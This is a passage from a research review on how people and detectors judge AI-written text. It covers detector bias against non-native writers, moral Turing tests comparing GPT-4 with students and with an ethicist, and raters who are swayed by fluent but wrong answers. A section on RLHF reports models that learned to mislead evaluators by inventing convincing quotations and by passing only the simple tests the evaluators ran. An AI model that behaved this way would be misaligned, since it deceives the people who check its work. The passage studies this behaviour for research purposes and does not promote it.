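Short training has helped less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which training raised accuracy on GPT-3's writing to only about 55%. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), an experiment with news articles, participants could not tell human from machine text overall. Their accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 articles, but after about 30 it fell and they increasingly answered "fake", probably from fatigue. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026), however, cites studies in which people became accurate after some training, and presents a detector that explains its verdicts so that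 users can learn from them.

Seeing a lot of AI text may not be enough to learn to recognise it. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) summarises research by Chein and colleagues in which detection ability correlated with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but not with social media use. The readers in Russell's study had worked on chatbot prose as writers and editors. That experience may have taught them the signs, but people who choose such work may also already pay closer attention to prose.

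### Automated detectors and non-native writers

Software that labels text as human or machine-written can rely on the wrong cues too. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were almost always right about the American essays. They wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays on average, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector, according to Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

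The probable cause is low perplexity, which means that a language model can easily predict the words of a text. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, and so does the writing of people with a limited vocabulary. Liang and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT reword the essays. When it made the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged fewer of them, even though a machine had now helped write them. When it simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

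Later work confirms that detectors respond to style but complicates the explanation. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 openly available detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, each before and after editing by a native speaker. Author and content stay the same within each pair, so any change in score must come from the edits. The detectors wrongly flagged between 0% and 100% of the manuscripts from before ChatGPT.

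Editing lowered the false positive rate of the detector MAGE on these older manuscripts from 17% to 8% but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT from 25% to 32%, which suggests that simple wording is not the whole problem. Only 7 of the 13 detectors changed by an amount that Park and colleagues consider practically important. They had no manuscripts by native speakers, so they could not test whether non-native writers still fare worse. A detector that flags every manuscript may simply have the wrong threshold for academic prose.

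The original result also has limits. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin, which sells a detector, found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, shorter than the company recommends. That paper also raises the possibility that detectors misjudge autistic people's writing, though the evidence so far is only anecdotal. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram wrongly labelled very few college admissions essays as AI, although Pangram made many more such errors when its "mixed" label counted as AI. The low error rates are reassuring about applicants in general, but an overall rate can hide a higher one for a small group.

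A detector that rarely flags human text can still miss most machine text. Binoculars, an open detector, flagged almost none of Park's older manuscripts, but in Russell's study it caught only 7% of the articles that o1-Pro had written to avoid detection. Pangram caught at least 90% of them. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a different method of disguise got more than 96% of AI rewrites past both Pangram and GPTZero. Before any disguise, Pangram had flagged 64% to 80% of texts with only light edits, and GPTZero had flagged 38% to 49%.

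### The style that post-training adds

The best detectors may get much of their accuracy from recognizing the assistant-like style that models acquire in post-training. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions, such as Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had both versions continue the same human-written openings of news articles, college essays, fiction, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original and removed garbled output from the base models.

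The detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations as machine-written, but only 9.2% of the raw models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. In all five kinds of writing, the post-trained models also repeated fewer and shorter word-for-word passages from a large collection of pre-2023 text. Machines wrote all of these continuations, so the detectors were mostly responding to an assistant's style rather than to machine authorship. Anand and colleagues describe that style as polished and hedged, with affirming phrases and a very regular structure.

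This helps explain why the profile readers failed and Russell's five readers succeeded. Jakesch and colleagues had trained their models to imitate real profiles, and the generated profiles probably had little of an assistant's style. The articles in Russell's study came from post-trained chatbots, whose style a regular user can learn. Experience also mattered, since inexperienced readers did no better than chance on the same articles.

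No study here follows individual cues through successive models, so it is uncertain how fast they change, but some have changed within a single generation. In Russell's study, the names Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of articles by GPT-4o and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI released o1-Pro while the study was under way, and that model preferred the names of real people. It also wrote more informally, which misled the reader who took slang as a sign of human writing. Cues differ between companies too. A reader who looked mainly for overused words caught 97% of GPT-4o's articles but 80% of Claude's, because Claude overuses different words. The accuracy of detection software also varies by model. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) cites a test in which Binoculars was barely better than chance on text by Claude but did well on several other models.

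Grammatical mistakes have lasted longer as a cue. They pointed to a human author in the profiles by GPT-2 and GPT-3 and again in the articles of 2025, though a model can easily add them on request. *A Penny for Your Prompts* cites evidence that human writing is starting to resemble the output of language models, which would make even a well-informed reader wrongly accuse more people of using one. When Russell's experienced readers mistook a journalist for a machine, they cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, typically because the journalist had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial".

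## Comparing moral answers from people and models

When a person and a language model answer the same moral question, a researcher can ask a judge either who wrote each answer or which answer is morally better. The philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed both tests in 2000. In their Moral Turing Test, the judge tries to tell a machine's moral discussion from a person's, and a machine that the judge can't identify counts as morally intelligent on some definitions. But a machine could fail by giving noticeably better answers than a person would, because the judge could use that difference to identify it. Their comparative Moral Turing Test avoids this problem by asking the judge which answers are more moral. The machine passes if its answers do at least as well as the person's.

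Like most preference tasks, the comparative test has no answer key, so a machine that only sounds more moral can pass. The result also depends on which person the machine is compared with.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran what they believe was the first systematic trial of both tests, with GPT-4 as the machine. In their simplified format, participants read short written answers and could not ask questions, and the researchers did not tell GPT-4 to pass for human.

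### Ten pairs of answers

Sixty-eight undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course explained in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five acts were moral transgressions, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Two raters chose the best student answer about each act. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers kept its first answer to each.

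They then recruited American adults, sampled to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. The abstract reports 299 participants, but the analysis covers 286 because 13 failed attention or comprehension checks.

In the first part, participants saw each pair of answers side by side, with no mention of AI. They answered ten questions about each pair, such as which writer was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more, and could state no preference. When the researchers asked who had written the answers, only seven participants suspected a computer, and more than half said undergraduates. In the second part, the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, showed the pairs again and asked participants to identify the chatbot's answer.

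The table shows how many more of the ten pairs GPT-4 won than the students did, on average. It also converts this lead into a win rate, counting "no preference" as half a win for each side.

| Question | GPT-4's lead, in pairs | GPT-4's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligent | 3.0 | 65% |
| More rational | 2.4 | 62% |
| Agree with more | 2.1 | 61% |
| More trustworthy | 1.5 | 58% |
| More virtuous | 1.2 | 56% |
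| Fairer | 1.1 | 56% |
| Better person | 1.1 | 55% |
| More compassionate | 0.0 | 50% |

GPT-4 was significantly ahead on the first seven questions. It had no significant lead on compassion, or on the two questions missing from the table, which asked who was more biased and who was more emotional. By Allen's criterion, it passed the comparative test, though the margins on the moral questions were small.

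GPT-4 failed the original test. Participants picked out its answer 71% of the time on average, and 80.1% of them were right on more than half of the pairs. Few participants used chatbots much, and those who did were no more accurate. In the experiment with newspaper articles, by contrast, only regular chatbot users did well. The task here was probably easier because it was a forced choice.

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have identified GPT-4 by the quality of its answers. If so, participants should have found GPT-4 easiest to identify where they most preferred its answers. They preferred its answers more strongly on the moral transgressions than on the conventional ones, but identified it slightly less often on the moral ones (70% against 73%). With only five pairs of each kind, this is only weak evidence that they were relying on something other than quality.

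The researchers do not conclude that GPT-4 has moral intelligence. They point out that criminal psychopaths can also distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. They worry that people may act on bad advice because its source seems virtuous.

### What the controls left in place

Aharoni and colleagues tried to keep style from affecting the verdicts. They corrected grammatical mistakes in both sets of answers. They also deleted phrases such as "in my opinion", because almost all of GPT-4's answers began that way. GPT-4's answers were originally much longer than the students', so the researchers told it to answer directly in at most 600 characters.

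That limit was too loose to make the lengths equal. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, 25% more than the students' 324, and even its shortest answer, at 331 characters, was longer than the students' average. The researchers varied the line spacing to make the difference less visible. They wanted to keep GPT-4's usual way of answering, so they did not ask it for shorter answers.

Choosing the best student answers favoured the students, which makes GPT-4's lead harder to dismiss. However, the raters selected answers that were relevant, gave at least one moral reason and seemed good and agreeable to them. They did not select for similarity to GPT-4's prose, so the students' answers could still differ from GPT-4's in vocabulary and tone.

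One pair concerns a man who robs a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs. In 46 words, the student writes that the man hurt someone innocent and robbed "a hard-working person" to feed his addiction. GPT-4's 58-word answer cites the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy", then uses "Additionally" to introduce the point that spending the money on drugs perpetuates a cycle of addiction and harm. GPT-4's answer sounds more like a textbook, and its argument is also different. It is based on a violated right and wider consequences, whereas the student appeals to the victim's innocence and the robber's intentions. A participant who found GPT-4's answer more intelligent could have been responding to its wording, length or argument.

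At the end, the researchers asked participants how the two kinds of answer seemed to differ. About 70% ticked word choice, 70% ticked length, and 58% ticked how emotional the explanation was. 37% ticked grammar, even though the researchers had corrected the mistakes in both sets. Participants gave these reasons after learning that a chatbot was involved, so they are poor evidence of what influenced the earlier quality ratings.

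In their published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, Warren, Nichols and colleagues (2025) attribute GPT-4's apparent superiority to its style. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, summarise the reply as suggesting that specialised language and advanced psycholinguistic features (measurable properties of the wording) can predispose people to see a machine as morally superior. Eyal Aharoni and Eddy Nahmias answered the reply in the same journal.

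The original ten pairs alone are not enough to settle the causal claim in the reply's title. GPT-4's wording always appears with GPT-4's reasons, and ten pairs are too few to separate the effects of length, vocabulary and argument statistically. The original paper acknowledged that style and content may be hard to separate even conceptually, since readers use word choice to infer what a message means and therefore how good it is.

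### Answers shortened and given typos

Rewriting a model's answers can show more, because it changes their style but not their origin. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) did this in *A moral Turing test* with two early models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Their results may not hold for current models.

Thirty people and 30 runs of each model first answered 60 questions with a yes or no and a short justification. Some questions, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer, had no moral content. *Impersonal* dilemmas involved indirect harm, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. *Personal* dilemmas involved direct harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

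New participants then read about 46 answers each, one at a time, knowing that some came from AI. For each answer, they said whether a person or an AI had written it, whether they agreed with its yes or no, and whether they agreed with its justification. They earned a small bonus for each correct identification. They were right 64% of the time when the AI answers came from davinci-002 and 71% when they came from davinci-003. The newer model was easier to detect, perhaps because its answers often repeated the wording of the question and sounded pedantic.

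Participants agreed more with people on the non-moral questions. They agreed more with the models on the personal dilemmas, but this preference was statistically significant only for davinci-003. They showed no significant preference on the impersonal dilemmas.

Garcia and colleagues next had davinci-003 rewrite davinci-002's justifications to look human. They told it to keep the meaning, use simple language, stay under 120 characters, make occasional spelling mistakes and imitate three human examples. The model made too many mistakes, so the researchers corrected about a fifth of them. The rewritten answers then matched the human ones in length and number of typos.

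Another 77 participants judged this new set and detected the machine less often on all three kinds of question. On personal dilemmas their accuracy fell below 60%, though overall they still did better than chance. They also showed no significant preference for machine answers to personal dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues think this probably means that linguistic quality affects how acceptable a moral judgment seems.

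This second result is weak evidence. The rewritten answers came from davinci-002, and participants had shown no significant preference for that model's original answers either. The three sets of answers did differ significantly from one another, but much of that difference may come from davinci-003, whose answers were not rewritten. The rewriting also replaced abstract concepts with simple language and cut each justification to a sentence or two, which may have removed some of the reasons along with the style.

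### Cues to the author and cues to agreement

Garcia and colleagues also found that surface features of the original answers predicted whether participants thought a person had written them. These features were length, typos and first-person wording. In the rewritten set, participants still treated typos as a sign of a person, although human and machine answers now contained about the same number. In terms of Brunswik's lens model, participants still made some use of typos as a cue after typos had lost their validity.

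Of the three features, only first-person wording predicted agreement, and only in the rewritten set. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that these cues "influenced both detection and agreement". The detailed results support an influence on detection. They do not rule out a small effect on agreement, because they compare existing answers that also differed in other ways.

The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts, on the vocabulary of the justifications and found that particular words did predict agreement. Participants tended to disagree when a justification contained words such as "lives", "save" or "deaths", and to agree when it contained "murder". In the rewritten set, participants also took words about costs and benefits as a sign of AI authorship, even though the models were no more willing than people to sacrifice one person for several.

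These words have more to do with the substance of a moral argument than a typo does, but they also depend on which dilemma the answer is about. Words like "deaths" are common in answers to personal dilemmas, where participants may have been objecting to the proposed killing rather than to how the answer discussed it.

A model's verdicts can also affect how often people agree with it. On personal dilemmas, davinci-003 approved of the harmful act less often than the people did. Participants who also opposed such acts would have agreed with it more often regardless of its prose. The agreement score averaged responses to the verdict and to the justification, so davinci-003's lead may come as much from its conclusions as from its style. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not classify the answers by moral position, which makes the effects of verdict and style hard to separate.

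### The effect of believing that a machine wrote it

Participants in the same study agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, whether or not a machine had written them. This held on average for all three kinds of question, although on personal dilemmas the effect was significant only in the set with davinci-002.

Style could therefore affect agreement indirectly, because a typo makes an answer seem human and people may agree more with answers that seem human. This effect would be hard to detect. If typos made participants 10 percentage points more likely to think an answer was human, and thinking so made them 10 points more likely to agree, typos would raise agreement by only 1 point.

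As with the Czech poems, some participants may have concluded that a machine wrote an answer because they disliked it. To find out whether beliefs about authorship change preferences, an experimenter has to control what people are told about who wrote each answer.

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared preferences for human and AI advice with and without source labels. They used dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and randomly assigned 642 people to three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas, and 72.6% preferred advice from a human expert to advice from an AI. The second group read replies by Appiah and GPT-4 with the sources labelled, and 53.2% preferred Appiah's. The third group read the replies without labels, and 46.3% preferred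 Appiah's.

The labels thus added about 7 percentage points to the human columnist's result, with no change to the text. If the target trait is the quality of the advice, a label is a confounding cue, and so is any feature of the text that leads readers to guess the author.

Aharoni and colleagues largely avoided this influence by collecting the quality ratings before they mentioned AI, whereas participants in the study by Garcia and colleagues were looking for machines throughout. This may help explain why GPT-4 had a clear lead in the first study while the older models had no general advantage in the second, but the studies also differed in their dilemmas, models and human writers.

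### Competing with a newspaper columnist

Undergraduates set a low standard for moral advice, and GPT-4 might have beaten them only because they write less well. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, who is both an expert in ethics and a professional writer. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his.

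That comparison used 900 participants and 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In the first study, 501 American adults read moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other participants, and they also rated the model's slightly higher. Both studies varied who wrote the text, so the wording and the reasons changed together. But the comparison with Appiah makes it less likely that models win only against clumsy writers.

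Meincke and colleagues went further in their pilot study by trying to hold style constant. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example before asking it for advice on 20 other dilemmas. They chose dilemmas the newspaper published after GPT-4's release in March 2023, so the model could not have learned Appiah's replies in training. They note that GPT-4o might have seen some of the columns Dillion's study used.

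The 187 participants included business students, academics and clergy, and none of them knew which replies came from GPT-4. Some rated single replies for usefulness on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Others saw both replies and chose GPT-4's as the more useful in 57% of cases. Its share was 60% among people recruited online, 55.5% among the ethics experts and 51% among the business students, but only the online group's share was significantly above half. There were only 17 experts, so their result is weak evidence either way.

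If GPT-4 wrote like Appiah, a difference in style cannot explain its success, and readers must have found its content about as useful as his. But the imitation may have been imperfect. One sample reply can convey tone and structure, but GPT-4's answers might still have differed from Appiah's in length or clarity. Meincke and colleagues add that an earlier study had obtained similar results without giving the model an example. This could mean that tone matters little to such ratings, or that the example changed little.

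Neither study shows that the advice was morally sound. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that people who read quickly may reject an answer that Appiah had thought about at length. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers behind the style-matched comparison, says in the same article that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that its advice is good. Matching the model's style to Appiah's does not solve this problem, because both replies may be persuasive for reasons unrelated to their moral quality.

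### A warm or a businesslike adviser

*New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao varied a chatbot's manner. They recruited 447 people, mostly young and well educated, through a Chinese survey platform. Each participant first exchanged twenty turns with a chatbot about personal stress. One version of the chatbot was warm and supportive and used emojis, while the other was formal, logical and efficient.

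Participants then read either a life-and-death moral dilemma or a less serious one. The chatbot gave a scripted answer that either accepted harm to one person for the sake of others or refused to cause harm. The experiment varied the chatbot's manner, its moral position and the severity of the dilemma. Participants rated how much the chatbot seemed to be a moral agent, to have moral emotions and to be trustworthy.

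The chatbot's manner, warm or formal, had little effect by itself on perceived agency or emotion, but its effect varied with the stakes. When the stakes were low, participants tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy and more capable of moral emotion. When lives were at stake, they attributed more moral agency and emotion to the formal chatbot, particularly if it recommended the trade-off. A simple model in which a judge adds up cues gives warmth one fixed weight. These results suggest that the weight can change sign with the seriousness of the question, so an average over many questions could show no effect of warmth even if warmth affected judgments on most of them.

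The experiment shows how tone affects the moral qualities people see in a chatbot. It does not show whether tone explains why people prefer a model's answers to a person's, because it included no human adviser and did not measure whether the advice was good.

Liew and colleagues surveyed 758 people, nearly all aged 18 to 23, who imagined asking a chatbot for moral advice. Those who found chatbots likeable or intelligent also tended to see them as more moral. This fits a halo effect, in which one favourable impression spreads to unrelated qualities. But the researchers did not vary the chatbots' likeability or intelligence, so the survey cannot show that these impressions caused people to see chatbots as more moral.

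### How small a style effect would be enough

A small effect of style could explain GPT-4's lead over the undergraduates on virtue. In the model of a judge who adds up cues, GPT-4's 56% win rate corresponds to a weighted sum of about 0.15 standard deviations of the judge's noise. If both sets of answers were equally virtuous, a style advantage of that size would account for the whole lead. In the three-party Turing test, giving GPT-4.5 a slangy persona shifted the sum by about six times as much. Although the task was different, this shows that manner can have a much larger effect than the one needed here. A small real advantage in moral reasoning could also produce the lead, so we can't tell from its size which explanation is right.

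The differences between the ten questions are more informative. GPT-4's lead was largest on intelligence and rationality, smaller on virtue and fairness, and absent on compassion. If participants had only liked longer or more polished answers, they should have rated GPT-4 higher on compassion too. A formal, analytical style fits the results better, because it could make a writer seem clever without making them seem kind, but better arguments could also produce these results.

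Style is a weaker explanation for why participants preferred GPT-4 about twice as strongly on the moral transgressions as on the conventional ones. GPT-4 wrote its ten answers under the same length limit, so its style probably varied less than its subject matter did. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have justified its judgments of the moral cases more impartially and with more nuance than the students did, which would be a difference in content.

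In moral advice, some features of style may be part of the trait being judged. A columnist who replies considerately to a distressed reader is arguably treating that reader better, and a judge could reasonably count this in the reply's favour. It is harder to see why the word "autonomy" should make a condemnation of armed robbery more virtuous. An experimenter could test the influence of such wording by rewriting the students' reasons in GPT-4's wording, and GPT-4's reasons in the students', then checking whether participants' preferences follow the wording or the reasons.

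## Fluent and confident answers that contain errors

An experimenter can count a rater's mistakes when a question has a correct answer, which most moral questions do not have. A rater makes a mistake by choosing a polished wrong answer over a plain right one, or by judging a wrong answer to be correct.

### Planted errors

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) describes an early experiment with deliberately planted errors. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways and corrected its output by hand where it had not followed instructions. Some answers were right. Others contained minor errors such as invented names, major errors such as harmful advice, or the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each kind of answer had a version of about 100 words and another of about 50.

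The researchers hired 377 crowd workers to compare the answers in pairs, and 20 "experts" to compare a sample of 200 pairs. The experts held master's degrees from English-speaking countries but were not specialists in the subjects. The table gives some of the resulting Elo ratings, chess-style scores that start at 1,000 and rise with each win.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
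| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major factual errors, short | 937 | 832 |
| Grammatical mistakes, long | 1015 | 1108 |

A lead of $d$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, with a tie counting as half a win. A long answer with several major errors has an expected win rate of 58% against a short correct one under the crowd's ratings, but only 31% under the experts' ratings.

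Like the crowd, the experts preferred longer answers. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score by 121 points with the crowd and 133 with the experts. But major errors in a long answer lowered its score by only 66 points with the crowd, compared with 270 with the experts. The experts' figures are rough because some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons.

A rater can reasonably prefer a longer answer because it contains more information, but the crowd was evidently not trading accuracy for detail. When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy separately, the crowd still rated short answers with major errors (955) almost level with short correct ones (963). Some of the errors could be spotted without checking, such as an answer about stress that recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Many crowd workers were probably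 not reading closely. Careless verdicts pull all ratings towards 1,000, but carelessness alone cannot lift long wrong answers above short right ones, so length must also have influenced the verdicts.

### Assertive and cautious answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied the tone of answers instead of planting errors in them. The researchers gave five language models hidden instructions to answer in a certain tone, such as "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly. Crowd workers, who were told to check claims on Google or Wikipedia, then marked factual errors. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused to respond.

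| Instruction to the model | Crowd found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| None about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures rest on only about 60 answers per instruction, so the true error rates may differ less than the table suggests. The instructions also changed the content of the answers, not just their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Crowd workers missed far more errors in the assertive answers, but some of those errors may have been harder to find.

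To check the raters' attention, the researchers sometimes showed an answer next to a question it had not been written for. Crowd workers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though changing the question did not make the statements less true. This looks like the halo effect in reverse, and a good impression could presumably lead raters to overlook errors in the same way.

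### Longer explanations and greater confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) came closer to holding content fixed. Across its experiments, 301 people estimated how likely it was that a model's answer was correct. In the main comparison, the explanations had three lengths and three levels of stated confidence. The shortest were a single sentence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", while the long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Different people saw the same question with different versions of the explanation, so the model's choice of answer did not vary with the style.

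People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 as chance. It was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentences. In signal detection terms, length shifted people's criterion without improving their sensitivity. The long explanations contained more reasons, but these evidently did not help people who lacked the knowledge to assess them.

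Stated confidence also strongly affected trust. People trusted answers with "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least, although the researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to the model's actual confidence. In the cases where the phrase matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so trusting a confident tone helps when the tone is a valid cue.

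These participants had more chances to be overconfident than ordinary users would. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were uncertain, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

### After training on human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to predict human ratings and then train a language model to score well on it. If raters mistake polish for correctness, the language model may learn to produce convincing wrong answers.

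Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. They could see the passage and the model's argument for its answer. In the second, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it.

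After RLHF, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading task with one reward model, from 46.7% to 70.2% with another, and from 29.6% to 47.9% on the programming task. The researchers computed these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of the questions cannot explain the rise. Less effort doesn't explain it either, because readers used the full three minutes in both conditions and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

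Only part of the rise is due to style. The earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which readers easily noticed, while the later model argued more consistently. But the later model also invented more convincing quotations and statistics, which are errors of content. Its programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the students wrote. Training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, so the model had learned to pass the kind of check the evaluators used.

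In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question whether ordinary RLHF would have this effect. They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the reading questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model received none of the passage. A model trained this way can learn to sound right without learning to be right. When they supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%.

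The re-run covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. The criticism therefore doesn't change the finding that human evaluators approved more of the later model's wrong answers. But it undermines the claim that standard training caused the change, and the effect may be much smaller in a well-built system.

### Why raters go by style

Hosking and colleagues suggest that raters look for shortcuts. A rater can tell immediately whether an answer is fluent, but may need several minutes and a search engine to check whether it is true.

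A simple calculation shows how style can also discourage checking. Suppose a rater is about to approve an answer, thinks it is wrong with probability $q$, and would lose $L$ by approving a wrong one. Even a perfect check is worth its cost $c$ only if

$$c < qL.$$

Evaluators in Wen's reading task earned an extra $1.50 for a correct verdict. Checking an answer is therefore worth up to 60 cents to an evaluator who thinks there is a 40% chance of error, but only 15 cents to one who thinks the chance is 10%. If polished writing makes an error seem less likely, evaluators have less reason to look for it.

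This shortcut probably worked better when people wrote all the answers. Someone who doesn't understand a subject will usually struggle to explain it at length in clear, confident prose, so good prose was some evidence of knowledge, though none of these experiments measured how strong that evidence was. A language model can write equally fluent explanations for right and wrong answers, so fluency is much weaker evidence that its answer is correct, but readers still rely on it.

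Preference training may remove the remaining clues. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had other language models judge answers to school arithmetic problems, first without the reasoning and then with it. When the judges saw the reasoning, they caught 72% of the wrong answers they had initially approved from one model before its preference training, and 60% of those from the same model after it. The researchers suspect that more fluent reasoning hid the errors. But the model's accuracy also changed during training, so the mistakes that remained may have been subtler.

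They also tested 19 students on competition-level mathematics. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the model's reasoning and 80.9% with it. This difference could easily be due to chance, and it gives no sign that the reasoning helped.

### What helps raters resist

A judge's knowledge helps only sometimes. In Wu and Aji's experiment, the better-educated raters penalised errors much more than the crowd did. But in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people who considered themselves knowledgeable judged the models' answers no better than others did.

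In Chanda, Wies and colleagues' *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, read an AI system's answer with its cited sources, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did.

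The researchers did not assign supporting citations at random. A physician who found a wrong answer plausible may have been more inclined to see support for it, and the cases are few. Perceived support was also a valid cue, since the AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most physicians saw support and 65.8% of the others. When physicians saw support, they corrected 93 of their own mistakes and abandoned only 15 right answers. Ignoring citations would have protected those 15 answers but probably lost many of the corrections.

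Counting citations is a poor way to judge an answer. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended to reward dense answers with many references even when the references were not credible or relevant. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) attributes specialists' failure to notice invented citations partly to the work of checking references in limited time.

More time to check answers should help judges catch errors. The correct answers in Wen's reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so careful readers could evidently work them out. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so it is unclear how much of the rise in wrong approvals a longer session would have prevented.

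The evidence for feedback is stronger. In Jones, Wong and colleagues' *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. For some, the adviser always argued for the right answer, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. Without feedback, the misleading adviser persuaded people 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the misleading adviser 21% of the time and the helpful one 67%.

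Feedback had not helped the readers of online profiles, who had few valid cues to learn, but here the adviser's record was a perfectly valid cue. Advisers' arguments were no more persuasive when they argued for the truth, except with people who had been very confident of their initial answer. Raters on most real tasks get no such feedback, because someone would first have to find the right answers.

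Shorter or better-organised explanations are a less certain remedy. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, showed 24 professionals fifteen GPT-5 analyses of short reasoning problems. The researchers had changed the conclusion in seven of them but left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch without outside knowledge. The estimated chance of rejecting a wrong output was 25% if it was short, 54% if medium and 31% if long. There were only seven wrong outputs, each for a different problem, so the pattern may have more to do with the problems than with length.

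Changes to layout have had mixed results in helping people find errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people found the exact step containing an error 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph and 66.1% of the time with ordinary text. But in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), the formats that participants rated best for checking led to the most false alarms on correct reasoning, and the least structured format did best overall. Because raters can misjudge which layouts help them find errors, designers should test layouts on answers with known errors instead of asking raters which they prefer.

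## How length, formatting and tone move votes in chatbot arenas

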